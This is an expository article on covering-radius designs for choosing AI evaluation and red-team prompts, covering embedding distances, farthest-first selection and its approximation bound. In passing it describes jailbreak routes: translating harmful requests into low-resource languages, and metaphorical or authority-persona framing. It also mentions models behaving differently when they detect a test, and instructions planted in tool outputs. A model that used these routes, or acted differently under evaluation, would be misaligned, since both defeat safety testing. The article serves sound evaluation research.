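# Covering-radius (minimax) designs for choosing evaluation and red-team prompts, and their guarantees in high dimension

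## What a covering radius is and what it promises

The covering radius of a set of test points is the largest distance from any point in a region to its nearest test point. A minimax design places a fixed number of test points so that this radius is as small as possible. Statisticians adopted the idea for computer simulations that are too slow to run at every input setting. Evaluators of AI language models face a similar problem. A model accepts any text, but they can test only a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, and they would like to know something about the rest. Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different twenty-token prompts.

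Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model with hostile inputs and look for prompts that draw out unsafe replies. A successful attack is easy to interpret because the tester has the prompt and the reply, but finding nothing is harder to interpret and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, does not mean that the risks are low. For example, in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The model gave no unsafe replies in English. When Gaikwad machine-translated the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, it gave 35 unsafe replies in 375 attempts.

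The usual statistical answer is to bound the rate of harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example: if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, then with 95% confidence the true harm rate is below 0.57%. But this bound applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Kaur gives a counterexample in which all the harm comes from a set of prompts that the test source almost never produces and real users almost always send. The tests would then find no harm, even though nearly every real conversation would produce it. Any claim about untested prompts therefore needs an assumption that links them to the tested ones.

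Covering arguments assume that the model treats nearby prompts alike. If every prompt that matters is close to some tested prompt, the tests then provide information about all of them, regardless of how common each one is. This is attractive for safety work because attackers do not draw prompts at random, and a bound on the average harm rate provides little assurance about the particular prompt an attacker picks.

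### Prompts as points

To measure distances between prompts, we first have to represent the prompts as points. An encoder is a model that does this by mapping each text to a vector, typically a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, called the text's embedding. Developers train encoders so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The encoder is separate from the target model, the one under evaluation, and prompts that one model represents similarly are not guaranteed to be represented similarly by the other.

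The two common distances are Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between coordinates, and cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. When all vectors have length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both distances rank pairs of prompts in the same order. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), a study of the rationales that models give about persuasive images, uses this fact. In benchmark design, *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) treats prompts with nearby embeddings as redundant, because they waste testing budget and give extra weight to whatever skill they share.

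The region is the set of points that the tests are meant to cover. The pool is the finite set of candidate prompts from which the evaluator chooses, and the test set, or design, is the n prompts that the evaluator gives the target model. Each test yields a numerical score, such as a harm rating from 0 to 1.

### The covering radius and its other names

Write R for the region, T for the test set and ‖x − t‖ for the distance between two points. The covering radius is

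r(T) = max over x in R of [ min over t in T of ‖x − t‖ ].

The inner minimum is the distance from a point x to its nearest test point, and the outer maximum is the largest such distance over all x in the region. *Covering of high-dimensional sets* (Zhigljavsky and Noonan, 2022) also gives an equivalent description: r(T) is the smallest radius at which equal balls centred on the test points cover the whole region. A minimax design is a set T of n points with the smallest possible r(T). The name is slightly inaccurate, as Pronzato and Müller (2011) remark in *Design of computer experiments*, since the designer minimises a maximum of a minimum, and "minimaximin" would be more accurate.

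On the interval from 0 to 1, the n points with the smallest covering radius are (2i − 1)/(2n) for i from 1 to n, and that radius is 1/(2n). For example, four points go at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and every point on the interval is within 1/8 of the nearest of them.

The same formula works with the pool in place of the region. Over a pool of ten thousand prompts, the maximum runs over ten thousand known points, so a computer can find it exactly. The result describes how well the tests represent those prompts, but it guarantees nothing about prompts outside the pool. If the pool lies inside the region, the radius over the region is at least as large and may be much larger. Researchers often have only the pool to work with. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* measured coverage over a pool of generated rationales because the full space of valid ones could not be observed, and it labelled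 the result a proxy. A claim about the region is harder to support than a claim about the pool, and a claim about what the target model will do is harder still.

The literature on this quantity is scattered because several fields developed it independently. Approximation theorists call it the fill distance, researchers in numerical integration call it dispersion, and probabilists, as Zhigljavsky and Noonan note, call it a coverage threshold. Operations researchers call the task of minimising it the k-center or p-centre problem. An example is placing k warehouses so that the longest distance from any customer to the nearest warehouse is as short as possible. *Optimal Covering Points and Related Problems* (Tzou and Wetton, 2014) mentions service centres and wireless transmitters as applications. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the operations-research name for a method of choosing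 training examples in an embedding space, which *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) reviews.

The statistical formulation comes from Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker's *Minimax and maximin distance designs* (1990). According to *Minimax Distance Designs In 2-Level Factorial-Experiments*, by John, Johnson and colleagues, the criterion is distinctive because it assumes no underlying model of the response. Most older design criteria start from an equation with unknown coefficients and choose the tests that estimate those coefficients most precisely. Nobody has an equation for how harmfulness varies across prompts, so a criterion that doesn't need one suits evaluators.

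### Four test points in a square

For example, the region could be the unit square, with test points at (1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 3/4), (3/4, 1/4) and (3/4, 3/4). Each test point is the center of a smaller square with sides of length 1/2, and is the nearest test point to everything in that square. The farthest places in the smaller square are its corners, which are 1/4 away horizontally and 1/4 vertically. The covering radius is therefore √(1/16 + 1/16) = √2/4, or about 0.354.

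Nine points of the square are this far from their nearest test. One is the centre, which is equally far from all four tests. The midpoints of the four sides are each equally far from two tests, and the four outer corners each have a single nearest test. No other placement of four points has a smaller covering radius. Joós (2019), in *On covering the square flat torus by congruent discs*, lists √2/4 as the smallest possible radius and credits the proof to A. Bezdek and K. Bezdek.

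If the evaluator adds a fifth test at the centre, the covering radius does not change, because the outer corners and the side midpoints are still 0.354 from their nearest test. Even the best arrangement of five points only reduces the radius to 0.326. The covering radius is a maximum, so it depends only on the worst-covered points, and most of the square is much closer to a test. In the four-point design, the average distance from a random point to its nearest test is about 0.19, and balls of radius 0.25 around the tests contain 79% of the area. With prompts, a few odd candidates far from everything else can determine the covering radius for an entire pool.

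Another way to spread points out uses only the distances between them. The separation of a design is the smallest distance between any two of its test points, and a maximin design makes the separation as large as possible. For four points in the square, the maximin design puts one in each corner. This raises the separation from 1/2 to 1 but doubles the covering radius to 0.707, the distance from the centre to each corner. *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings* (2021) gives a short argument for why maximin designs tend to put points near the edges. If no test point lay on the boundary, one could enlarge the whole arrangement slightly and so increase every distance between tests.

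Pronzato and Müller explain the difference with a restaurant. A maximin design suits diners who do not want the next table to overhear them, and a minimax design suits a waiter who wants to be close to a table wherever he stands. Evaluators need a minimax design but often settle for a maximin one because separation is much easier to compute. For 500 prompts, separation takes 124,750 pairwise distances, whereas the covering radius requires searching the region for its worst-covered point. The drawback, as the square shows, is that separation reveals near-duplicate prompts but not a large hole in the middle of the region.

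### From distance to behaviour

Suppose an evaluator has a design with a small covering radius, and every test has come back clean. The conclusion that the target model also behaves well on the untested prompts rests on a chain of three links:

1. Coverage: every relevant prompt lies near a tested one.
2. Smoothness: nearby prompts produce similar behaviour.
3. Measurement: the evaluator measured the tested behaviour correctly.

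The geometry provides only coverage. Kaur sets similar requirements for a safety evaluation: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the prompts tested.

The standard measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in score per unit of distance between two prompts. If f(x) is the score on prompt x, the constant is the smallest number L for which |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L‖x − z‖ for every pair of prompts x and z. The score on an untested prompt can then differ from the score on the nearest tested prompt by at most L times the covering radius. L depends on the target model's behaviour and on the encoder, and it can't be learned by placing the tests carefully.

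The mathematician A. G. Sukharev showed, in work that Zhigljavsky and Noonan summarise, that a design with the smallest covering radius is the best worst-case plan for finding the extreme value of a function with Lipschitz constant L, whatever L is. An evaluator can thus choose the prompts well without knowing L, and needs L only to attach a number to the result. Sukharev's comparison includes adaptive strategies, which choose each test based on earlier results. Adapting doesn't help in the worst case because every early result may be uninformative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists the ability to adapt to a specific system as one of red-teaming's main advantages, and early results on real models usually do give an attacker something to follow up.

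Gaikwad's translated requests show that a failure of coverage can be hard to tell from a failure of smoothness. An encoder that handles many languages well would probably put a Swahili request very near its English original. The tested English prompt then covers the Swahili one, and the change in behaviour over such a small distance means that L is very large. An encoder trained mostly on English might put the two far apart. In that case the function can be smooth, and the English test set did not cover the Swahili prompt. Gaikwad did not measure embedding distances, so the experiment is compatible with either explanation. The unsafe reply is the same in both cases, but extra tests fix a gap in coverage and do little for a score that jumps between neighbouring prompts.

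Measurement can go wrong even at the tested prompts. Gaikwad used a small classifier to label replies as safe or unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six Yoruba replies behind one of the highest rates in the experiment. Gaikwad also dropped a set of copyright prompts after finding that they measured capability, because the model would reproduce English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent ones in Yoruba. Chance can also hide a failure. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where evaluators sampled five replies to each prompt. One of the four prompts they flagged had produced a bad reply in only about half of the samples, so a single reply could easily have missed the problem. A model that detects a test may also behave differently than it does in use.

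Coverage depends on which prompts the evaluator counts as relevant. Kaur encoded the prompts of two benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench, along with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another and only 0.055 to the user queries. Tests from these benchmarks might well achieve a small covering radius over a region of similar prompts, but they would leave much of the ordinary traffic far from any test. Kaur notes that the comparison is with ordinary use and does not measure how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, for which no large public collection seems to exist.

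## Choosing the region to cover and the distance to measure

A covering radius means little until the evaluator has specified the region, because a test set can cover one region well and another badly, as Kaur's benchmarks probably would. The four main candidates are a finite pool of prompts, the embeddings of every text anyone could write, the whole sphere or cube around those embeddings, and a hand-built space with a few named axes.

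### Four regions

Over a finite pool, a covering radius of r means that every prompt in the pool is within r of a tested prompt. The pools in *Consistent and Distinctive*, for example, are four benchmarks of 446 to 1,000 prompts. Anyone who has the pool, the tested prompts and the encoder can recompute the radius, and a single prompt in the pool that is farther than r from every tested prompt refutes the claim. But the evaluator chose the pool, and the claim doesn't cover anything users type that isn't in it.

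The evaluator could instead claim that every text anyone could write is within r of a test. This is closer to what one would want to say about attackers. Outsiders can easily challenge the claim by writing a prompt, embedding it and measuring the distance to the nearest test. A single prompt beyond r disproves the claim. Confirming it is much harder, because there are far too many texts to check. A failed search for a distant prompt is some evidence for the claim, with the same limits as a failed search for attacks.

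Many encoders output vectors of length one, so their embeddings lie on a sphere. A design that covered the whole sphere would cover every possible text, and a mathematician could check its coverage without running the target model. But a design would fail this check if it missed a single point on the sphere, even one that is not the embedding of any text.

The tests also have to be prompts, so they can only go where prompts embed. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) explains that trained encoders crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a large positive cosine. Suppose every embedding is less than 90 degrees from the central direction of the cone. The opposite point of the sphere is then more than √2 from every prompt, so no number of tests can bring the covering radius of the sphere below √2. A cube drawn around the embeddings has a similar problem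 at its corners.

In a hand-built space, people choose a few properties of prompts, such as how direct a request is, and score each prompt on them. A small radius then means that every combination of scores has a tested prompt nearby. To refute this claim, a critic needs a prompt whose scores are far from those of every tested prompt, and the two sides may disagree about the scores. A harmful prompt that differs from the tested prompts only in a property that isn't scored does not refute the claim.

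### Why much of the space may be empty

Prompts are discrete, so they can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, but the embedding space is continuous. The embeddings of all texts up to a given length form a finite set, which has no volume, so almost every point on the sphere corresponds to no prompt.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) also start from a finite set of prompts. They proved that a standard language model almost surely gives different prompts different internal vectors, and in billions of comparisons on six models they found no two prompts with the same vector. Sentence encoders can behave differently. For instance, an encoder that cuts off long inputs gives the same vector to any two texts that differ only after the cut.

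In practice, it matters how big the gaps are. Some older evidence comes from text autoencoders, which compress a text into a vector and then reconstruct it. *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision* (2019) found signs of vacant regions in the vector space of such a model, and the problem was worse for text than for images. Nobody seems to have mapped the gaps in a current encoder.

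An evaluator who finds a badly covered point on the sphere therefore can't tell from geometry alone whether it is a missing test or just empty space. Converting the point back into text doesn't resolve this, because the recovered prompt has its own embedding, which may be some distance from the original point. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021), which studied vectors fed directly into a language model, points out that infinitely many vectors convert back to the same text under a nearest-neighbour rule.

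### A region with two named axes

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) avoid these gaps by building a much smaller space. Its first axis, query indirection, runs from 0 for a direct request to 1 for a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one. The second, authority framing, runs from 0 for no claimed authority to 1 for a strong administrator or expert persona. GPT-5-Mini scores each prompt on both axes, which places the prompt in the unit square.

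They divide the square into a 25 × 25 grid and search for prompts to fill the 625 cells. The search starts from 100 seed prompts and repeatedly rewrites prompts it has already found, half the time by shifting them along one of the axes. In each cell it keeps only the prompt that drew the most harmful reply. Each cell has sides of 0.04, so two prompts in the same cell are at most 0.057 apart. If the search filled every cell, 625 prompts would cover the whole square to within that distance, but it left more than a quarter of the cells empty on each of the three main target models.

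Using so few axes makes this practical, but it also hides many differences between prompts. A request for malware and a request for self-harm advice can land on the same point if both are equally direct and claim equal authority. The axes also ignore language, length and encoding tricks. If two prompts at the same point draw replies with different harm scores, the score has no finite Lipschitz constant in this space, because it changes over a distance of zero. Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that the projection loses information and that the full structure of failures probably has more dimensions. The coordinates also depend on the scoring model, GPT-5-Mini, which was one of the three targets.

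Other researchers have chosen different axes. *Diverse Prompts* (2025) used features such as reasoning depth and the number of worked examples. *DeepHyperion* (2021), which used the same kind of grid to test other deep-learning systems, warns that the method depends on experts being able to define meaningful features, which is difficult when inputs are complex. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues defined 18 scales for the demands that a test question makes, including logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. A language model applied their written rubrics to 16,108 questions.

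The 18 scales are the best evidence that named axes can capture something real. They predicted more accurately than an embedding-based predictor whether a model would answer a new question correctly, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. That was a test of ability, though, and harmful behaviour may need other axes. Adding axes also multiplies the number of combinations, and 18 scales with only six levels each allow about 100 trillion.

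Test scenarios can fill every cell of a coverage grid and still miss a rule that the grid leaves out. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) had a model read the written policy of an airline customer-service agent and generate 90 test scenarios, which filled every cell of a grid of 30 requirements by three kinds of scenario. Yadav then damaged the agent in seven ways, including deleting the policy's rule on cancellations within 24 hours. None of the scenarios tested that rule, because the model had not extracted it as a requirement and so the grid had no cell for it.

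### From cosine similarity to distance

Encoder software usually reports cosine similarity, whereas covering arguments are easier to state in Euclidean distance. For any two vectors x and z,

‖x − z‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖z‖² − 2 x·z.

If both have length one, the first two terms are each 1 and x·z is the cosine similarity s, so

‖x − z‖² = 2 − 2s.

A similarity of 0.8 gives a distance of √(2 − 1.6) = √0.4, or about 0.632. A similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of 0.316, and a similarity of 0 gives 1.414. The largest possible distance is 2.

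Euclidean distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that going from x to z through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Many proofs about coverage rely on this property, but cosine distance violates it. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two 45-degree steps have cosine distances of 0.293 each, which add up to 0.586, while the direct distance is 1.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders against human similarity labels for sentence pairs. On the ten encoders whose embeddings spread fairly evenly, the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001. On the other nine, where a few directions dominate, the best alternatives gained 0.055 on average. These were measures that a few large coordinates can't dominate, such as ones that compare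 the rank order of coordinates. An evaluator can check for this problem by computing the largest single coordinate's share of total variance, and Parupudi treats more than 1% as a warning sign. Because the labels record human judgements of similarity, the study doesn't show which distance best tracks a target model's behaviour.

### Why radii from different encoders don't compare

A covering radius of 0.632, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8 between unit-length embeddings, can ensure close similarity in meaning with one encoder and almost no similarity with another. Tacheny ran six encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. The share of pairs that reached a cosine of 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5%, depending on the encoder.

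Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, found the same thing with sentences from scientific papers and from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The average distance between two sentences was about 0.2 with the encoder e5-large, 0.6 with bge-large and 0.8 with all-mpnet. If these are cosine distances, they correspond to root-mean-square Euclidean distances of 0.63, 1.10 and 1.26. A covering radius of 0.632 with e5-large would therefore mean only that each prompt is about as close to its nearest test as two arbitrary sentences from the same book are to each other.

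For this reason, researchers often express thresholds as percentiles of observed distances. *Consistent and Distinctive* estimates the distribution of distances from 10,000 random pairs for each encoder and distance measure, and sets its thresholds between the 10th and 95th percentiles. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) also sets each encoder's threshold from that encoder's own similarity scores, after finding a 1.73-fold spread between encoders. If a covering radius is at the 2nd percentile, even the worst-covered prompt is closer to its nearest test than 98% of random pairs are to each other.

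Percentiles depend on the sample. Adding many unrelated prompts to the pool makes typical distances larger, so the same radius falls at a lower percentile and looks better. Tacheny instead fits an increasing curve from each encoder's cosine to human similarity ratings. On the original benchmark, this made one threshold work about equally well for all six encoders, but the fitted values did not carry over to two datasets with different rating instructions. Rescaling also cannot remove disagreements about order. Two encoders disagree about which of two sentence pairs is more similar in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on the encoders.

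### Instructions and long prompts

Changing a single encoder's settings also changes the region. Many recent encoders take a short instruction along with the text, such as a request to find similar sentences. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts under different instructions and measured how evenly the embeddings spread, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. The encoder gte-Qwen2 scored 0.005 with classification instructions and 0.078 with instructions for judging similarity, and the intrinsic dimension also changed.

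Encoders follow instructions poorly, so we can't rely on telling one to arrange prompts by harmfulness. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tried about 50 instructions on eight encoders and found that the best retrieval scores usually came from instructions that barely moved the embeddings. For one of the strongest encoders, a string of random keystrokes was among the best instructions.

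The wording of the instruction given to the encoder also matters. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested around 40 wordings per task and could put any of six encoders in first place by choosing which wording each one received. An evaluator could likewise try wordings until the radius looked small, so it makes sense to fix the instruction in advance and publish it. The same instruction also needs to be used for the tests and the rest of the region, whereas search systems often attach one only to the query.

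Long prompts cause a different problem, because every encoder has an input limit and drops any text beyond it without warning (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). With a limit of 512 tokens, two prompts that share their first 512 tokens are at distance zero, even if one ends with a harmful request. Even within the limit, text near the end can affect the embedding less. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) found across eight encoders that adding irrelevant text to the start of a document lowered its similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than adding the same text to the end.

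A common remedy is to split the prompt into chunks, embed each one and average the results. *Consistent and Distinctive* does this with 510-token chunks for its smaller encoders and gives its larger ones the full text. Averaging includes the end of the prompt but dilutes its effect. Suppose a prompt has nine harmless chunks that share one embedding and a tenth chunk of equal length, a harmful request, whose embedding is at right angles to theirs. After averaging and rescaling to length one, the prompt is only 0.11 from a prompt whose ten chunks all have the harmless embedding.

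Gao and colleagues proved more generally that averaging vectors with randomly chosen others reduces the mean distance between them, and that including more vectors in each average reduces it further. A pool of long, varied prompts can therefore have a small covering radius because averaging has moved its vectors closer together, without the tests being any more representative.

### System prompts, conversations and tools

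The target model's input usually includes more than the user's message. Developers add a system prompt, or standing set of instructions, and the input may also include earlier turns of the conversation and the output of tools such as web search. *Consistent and Distinctive* uses only single-turn benchmarks so that each item is an independent text, and Munshi and colleagues leave longer conversations for later work.

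Changing these surroundings can change the behaviour even when the user's side stays the same. When Yadav removed the airline agent's cancellation tool, the pass rate on the 12 generated scenarios that involved the tool fell by 67 percentage points. The scenarios did not change, so an encoder given only their text would have mapped them to the same points.

The evaluator can embed the whole transcript, but long transcripts run into input limits, and a long system prompt shared by every transcript tends to pull the embeddings closer together. Embedding the system prompt, user message and tool output separately and joining the vectors end to end keeps each part distinct, but makes the region to cover much larger. In a conversation, each user turn responds to the target model's last reply, so the evaluator can't list the possible conversations in advance, and they differ between target models.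 Tool outputs may come from strangers, including attackers who plant instructions on a web page for the model to read.

The simplest option is to hold the system prompt and tools fixed and cover only the user's first message. The resulting claim applies only to that configuration, so the evaluator has to test again when the developer changes it.

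## Selecting the prompts

After fixing a region and a distance, the evaluator chooses the tests. Each test has to be a real prompt, so in practice the evaluator picks n prompts from a pool of N candidates, trying to make the covering radius over the pool as small as possible. Trying every combination is infeasible, since there are about 10⁸⁶⁰ ways to choose 500 prompts from 10,000. But a very simple procedure always finds a set whose covering radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

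### Farthest-first selection

The procedure repeatedly adds the prompt that is farthest from everything chosen so far:

1. Choose any prompt as the first test, and record every prompt's distance to it.
2. Find the prompt with the largest recorded distance and add it to the test set.
3. Compute every prompt's distance to the new test. Where this is smaller than the recorded distance, record it instead.
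4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n tests.

The number recorded for each prompt is the distance to its nearest test, so the largest number is the current covering radius over the pool. Each round takes N distance calculations, and the whole run takes about nN. Choosing 500 tests from a pool of 10,000 therefore takes about 5 million calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Embedding the pool will usually take longer.

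Gonzalez (1985) published the procedure and proved its guarantee in *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance*. Statisticians call it coffee-house design (Pronzato, 2017, *Minimax and maximin space-filling designs*). Because the test set grows one prompt at a time, the guarantee holds at every size. If the evaluator runs the tests in the order of selection and the money runs out after 300, those 300 still have a radius at most twice the smallest possible for 300 tests. An optimal design usually can't be extended to the optimal design for a larger size. On the interval from 0 to 1, the best single test is at 1/2, but the best pair is at 1/4 and 3/4.

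### Why the radius is at most twice the best

Let r* be the smallest covering radius that any n tests can achieve over the pool, and let r be the radius that farthest-first selection achieves. The claim is that r ≤ 2r*.

Any n + 1 prompts from the pool have a separation of at most 2r*. In the best design, each of these prompts is within r* of one of the n tests. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two of them are within r* of the same test, so by the triangle inequality those two are at most 2r* apart.

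Take the n tests that farthest-first selection chose and the prompt p that it would add next. The distance from p to its nearest test is r. The tests are also at least r apart. The procedure chose each test over p, so that test was at least as far from the earlier tests as p was, and p is at least r from all of them. These n + 1 prompts therefore have a separation of at least r. No n + 1 prompts can have a separation above 2r*, so r ≤ 2r*.

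Gonzalez stated the result for a slightly different goal, splitting the points into groups so that the largest distance within any group is as small as possible. Pronzato gives the version for the covering radius. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the pool, the number of dimensions or the starting prompt. The proof also doesn't require the best tests to be prompts, so the covering radius from farthest-first selection is at most twice that of the best design that could place its tests anywhere in the embedding space.

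The argument needs the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply directly to cosine distance. On unit-length embeddings, farthest-first selection chooses the same prompts with cosine distance as with Euclidean distance, but a factor of 2 in Euclidean distance becomes a factor of 4 in cosine distance.

### Nine prompts on a line

Suppose the pool has nine prompts at positions 0, 1, …, 8 on a line, and the evaluator can test only two. If farthest-first selection starts from 0, it adds 8. The prompt at 4 is then 4 away from both selected prompts, so the radius is 4. Choosing {2, 6} instead halves the radius to 2, because every prompt is within 2 of a selected one.

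The procedure would next add the prompt at 4. This prompt can be used to show that no pair of tests has a radius below 2. With only two tests, two of the three prompts at 0, 4 and 8 must share a nearest test. Those two prompts are at least 4 apart, so the test must be at least 2 from one of them.

This works for any pool. The distance to the next prompt is r, so r/2 is a lower bound on the radius of every design with n tests. The evaluator never learns r* exactly from this, but knows that it lies between r/2 and r. On the line, continuing the same run gives:

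| Tests | Farthest-first choice | Its radius | Lower bound | Best possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0, 8, 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 8, 4, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 8, 4, 2, 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The procedure gives a covering radius twice the optimum for one to four tests and equal to the optimum for five. Trying other starting prompts helps a little. With two tests, six of the nine possible starting prompts give a radius of 3 and the other three give 4, so none leads to the best pair.

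### Can another algorithm do better?

Hochbaum and Shmoys proved in *A Best Possible Heuristic for the k-Center Problem* (1985) that, in general, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 2 unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. *Tight Lower Bounds for Approximate & Exact k-Center in R^d* (2022) reviews a stronger version, in which guaranteeing a factor below 2 stays hard even if the running time may grow arbitrarily fast with the number of tests, as long as it grows only polynomially with the size of the pool.

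These results cover any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The known limit for Euclidean distance is slightly lower. According to *On Small Pair Decompositions for Point Sets* (2026), Feder and Greene showed that it is hard to guarantee a factor below about 1.822 for points in the plane. A plane fits inside any higher-dimensional space, so the same limit applies to embeddings. Some algorithms get arbitrarily close to the optimum when the dimension is low, but the running time of one described in *Tight Lower Bounds* includes a factor of kᵏ for k tests, which exceeds 10¹³⁰⁰ for 500 tests.

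These results apply to the worst possible pool, and an ordinary pool may be much easier. Ren, You and colleagues (2023), in *A Global Optimization Algorithm for K-Center Clustering of One Billion Samples*, found exact optima for datasets of up to a billion points. Their algorithm assigns each centre a box that it must lie in. The distance from each data point to the nearest box gives a lower bound on the radius, and any actual choice of centres gives an upper bound. Farthest-first selection provides the initial upper bound. The algorithm then keeps splitting the boxes and discards every combination whose lower bound is at least as large as the best radius found so far.

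On average, the optimum was 25.8% below the best heuristic results. Ren and colleagues measured squared distance, so this is roughly 14% in ordinary distance, much less than the 50% that the factor of two allows. However, their billion-point dataset had at most 12 features. The algorithm can split any coordinate of any centre's box, so the number of coordinates it can split is the number of centres times the number of features. With 500 tests as centres and embeddings of length 1,000, that would be 500,000 coordinates.

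### Set covering

An older exact method turns the problem around and asks how many tests a given radius requires. Mak and Joseph (2016), in *Minimax and minimax projection designs using clustering*, describe a version that Tan published in 2013. For a radius S, each candidate j gets a variable Iⱼ, which is 1 if j is a test and 0 if it isn't. A solver for integer programs then finds

the minimum of I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N,

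subject to the condition that every prompt i has at least one test within S. To find the best radius for n tests, one looks for the smallest S at which the minimum is n or less. On the line, S = 1 requires three tests and S = 2 requires two, so the best radius for two tests is 2.

The best radius equals the distance between two prompts in the pool. A pool of 1,000 prompts has 499,500 such distances, and a binary search through the sorted list finds the best radius in about 19 runs of the solver. The solver uses only the list of which pairs of prompts are within S of each other, so the number of embedding dimensions doesn't matter, and the distances don't have to satisfy the triangle inequality. An evaluator with a target radius can skip the search and run the solver once to find how many prompts the test set needs.

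The drawback is that the pool must be small. Mak and Joseph put the limit at about 1,000 candidates for most desktop computers, and each of their own designs took nearly 30 minutes to compute. Related methods that Ren and colleagues review reached 1,817 points. Mak and Joseph also found that the resulting designs cover continuous regions badly, because 1,000 candidates are too few to represent even a square. This problem doesn't arise when the evaluator wants to cover only the pool itself. The four benchmarks in *Consistent and Distinctive* would all be small enough to try.

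### Minimax clustering

For larger pools, the evaluator can start from a reasonable design and improve it by moving the tests, much as k-means clustering moves its centres. Lloyd's algorithm, the standard one for k-means, alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its assigned points.

Mak and Joseph's minimax clustering changes only the second step. Each centre moves to the point z that minimises the average of ‖z − zᵢ‖^q over the points zᵢ in its group. With q = 2, z is the group's mean. A larger q gives more weight to the most distant points, and as q goes to infinity, z approaches the centre of the smallest ball that contains the whole group. Mak and Joseph use q = 10 as a compromise between accuracy and computing time. Like k-means, the method can get stuck in a mediocre arrangement, so they run ten designs in parallel, pull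 each one towards the best designs found so far, and finish with a search that tries to reduce the covering radius directly.

On the line, one update reaches the optimal radius. Starting from the farthest-first choice of 0 and 8, the prompts from 0 to 4 go to the test at 0 (4 is a tie) and those from 5 to 8 go to the test at 8. Moving the tests to the midpoints of these groups, 2 and 6.5, reduces the radius from 4 to 2. The lower bound from the previous run shows that this is optimal.

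Mak and Joseph compared their method, minimax clustering, with Tan's integer program, k-means and a design based on hierarchical clustering. They tested designs of 20 to 100 points in cubes of two to eight dimensions. In two and eight dimensions, minimax clustering had the smallest covering radius at every design size, and its lead was larger in eight. It took 15 to 90 seconds in two dimensions and four to eight minutes in eight. K-means was the fastest of the four and often did well, even though it is not designed to minimize the covering radius. In two dimensions it consistently beat both the integer program and hierarchical clustering.

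The updated centres are vectors, and unlike in a cube, where any point can be used, there may be no prompt at 6.5. The evaluator can replace each centre with the nearest prompt in the pool, but this can increase the radius. If every member of a group is within ρ of the centre, the nearest prompt is too, so the radius after the replacement is at most 2ρ. This guarantee is no better than the one farthest-first selection already provides.

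A variant that chooses each new centre from the pool avoids the problem. For each group, it picks as the test the prompt whose farthest fellow member is closest. The current test is among the options, so this step can never increase the radius, and neither can reassigning the prompts afterwards. A design that starts from farthest-first selection therefore keeps that method's factor-of-two guarantee and may improve on it. With 10,000 prompts in 500 groups of equal size, one round of updates requires computing only 95,000 distances. This looks like the most sensible choice for a pool too large for the integer program.

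### Keeping tests a fixed distance apart

The evaluator may prefer to choose a distance t instead of the number of tests. They then go through the pool in any order and keep each prompt that is at least t from every prompt already kept. The kept prompts therefore have a separation of at least t, and because every rejected prompt is less than t from a kept one, their covering radius within the pool is at most t. Mathematicians call such a set a net.

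Farthest-first selection also produces a net if it stops as soon as the radius drops below t, but the simple pass can handle prompts as they arrive. When a new jailbreak appears, the evaluator adds it if it is at least t from every existing test.

The number of tests depends on the order in which the pass considers the prompts. With t = 4 on the line, going from 0 upwards keeps 0, 4 and 8, whereas starting with 2 and then 6 keeps only those two. The pigeonhole argument limits how many extra tests a bad order can add, because if the pass keeps m prompts, any design with a radius below t/2 needs at least m tests.

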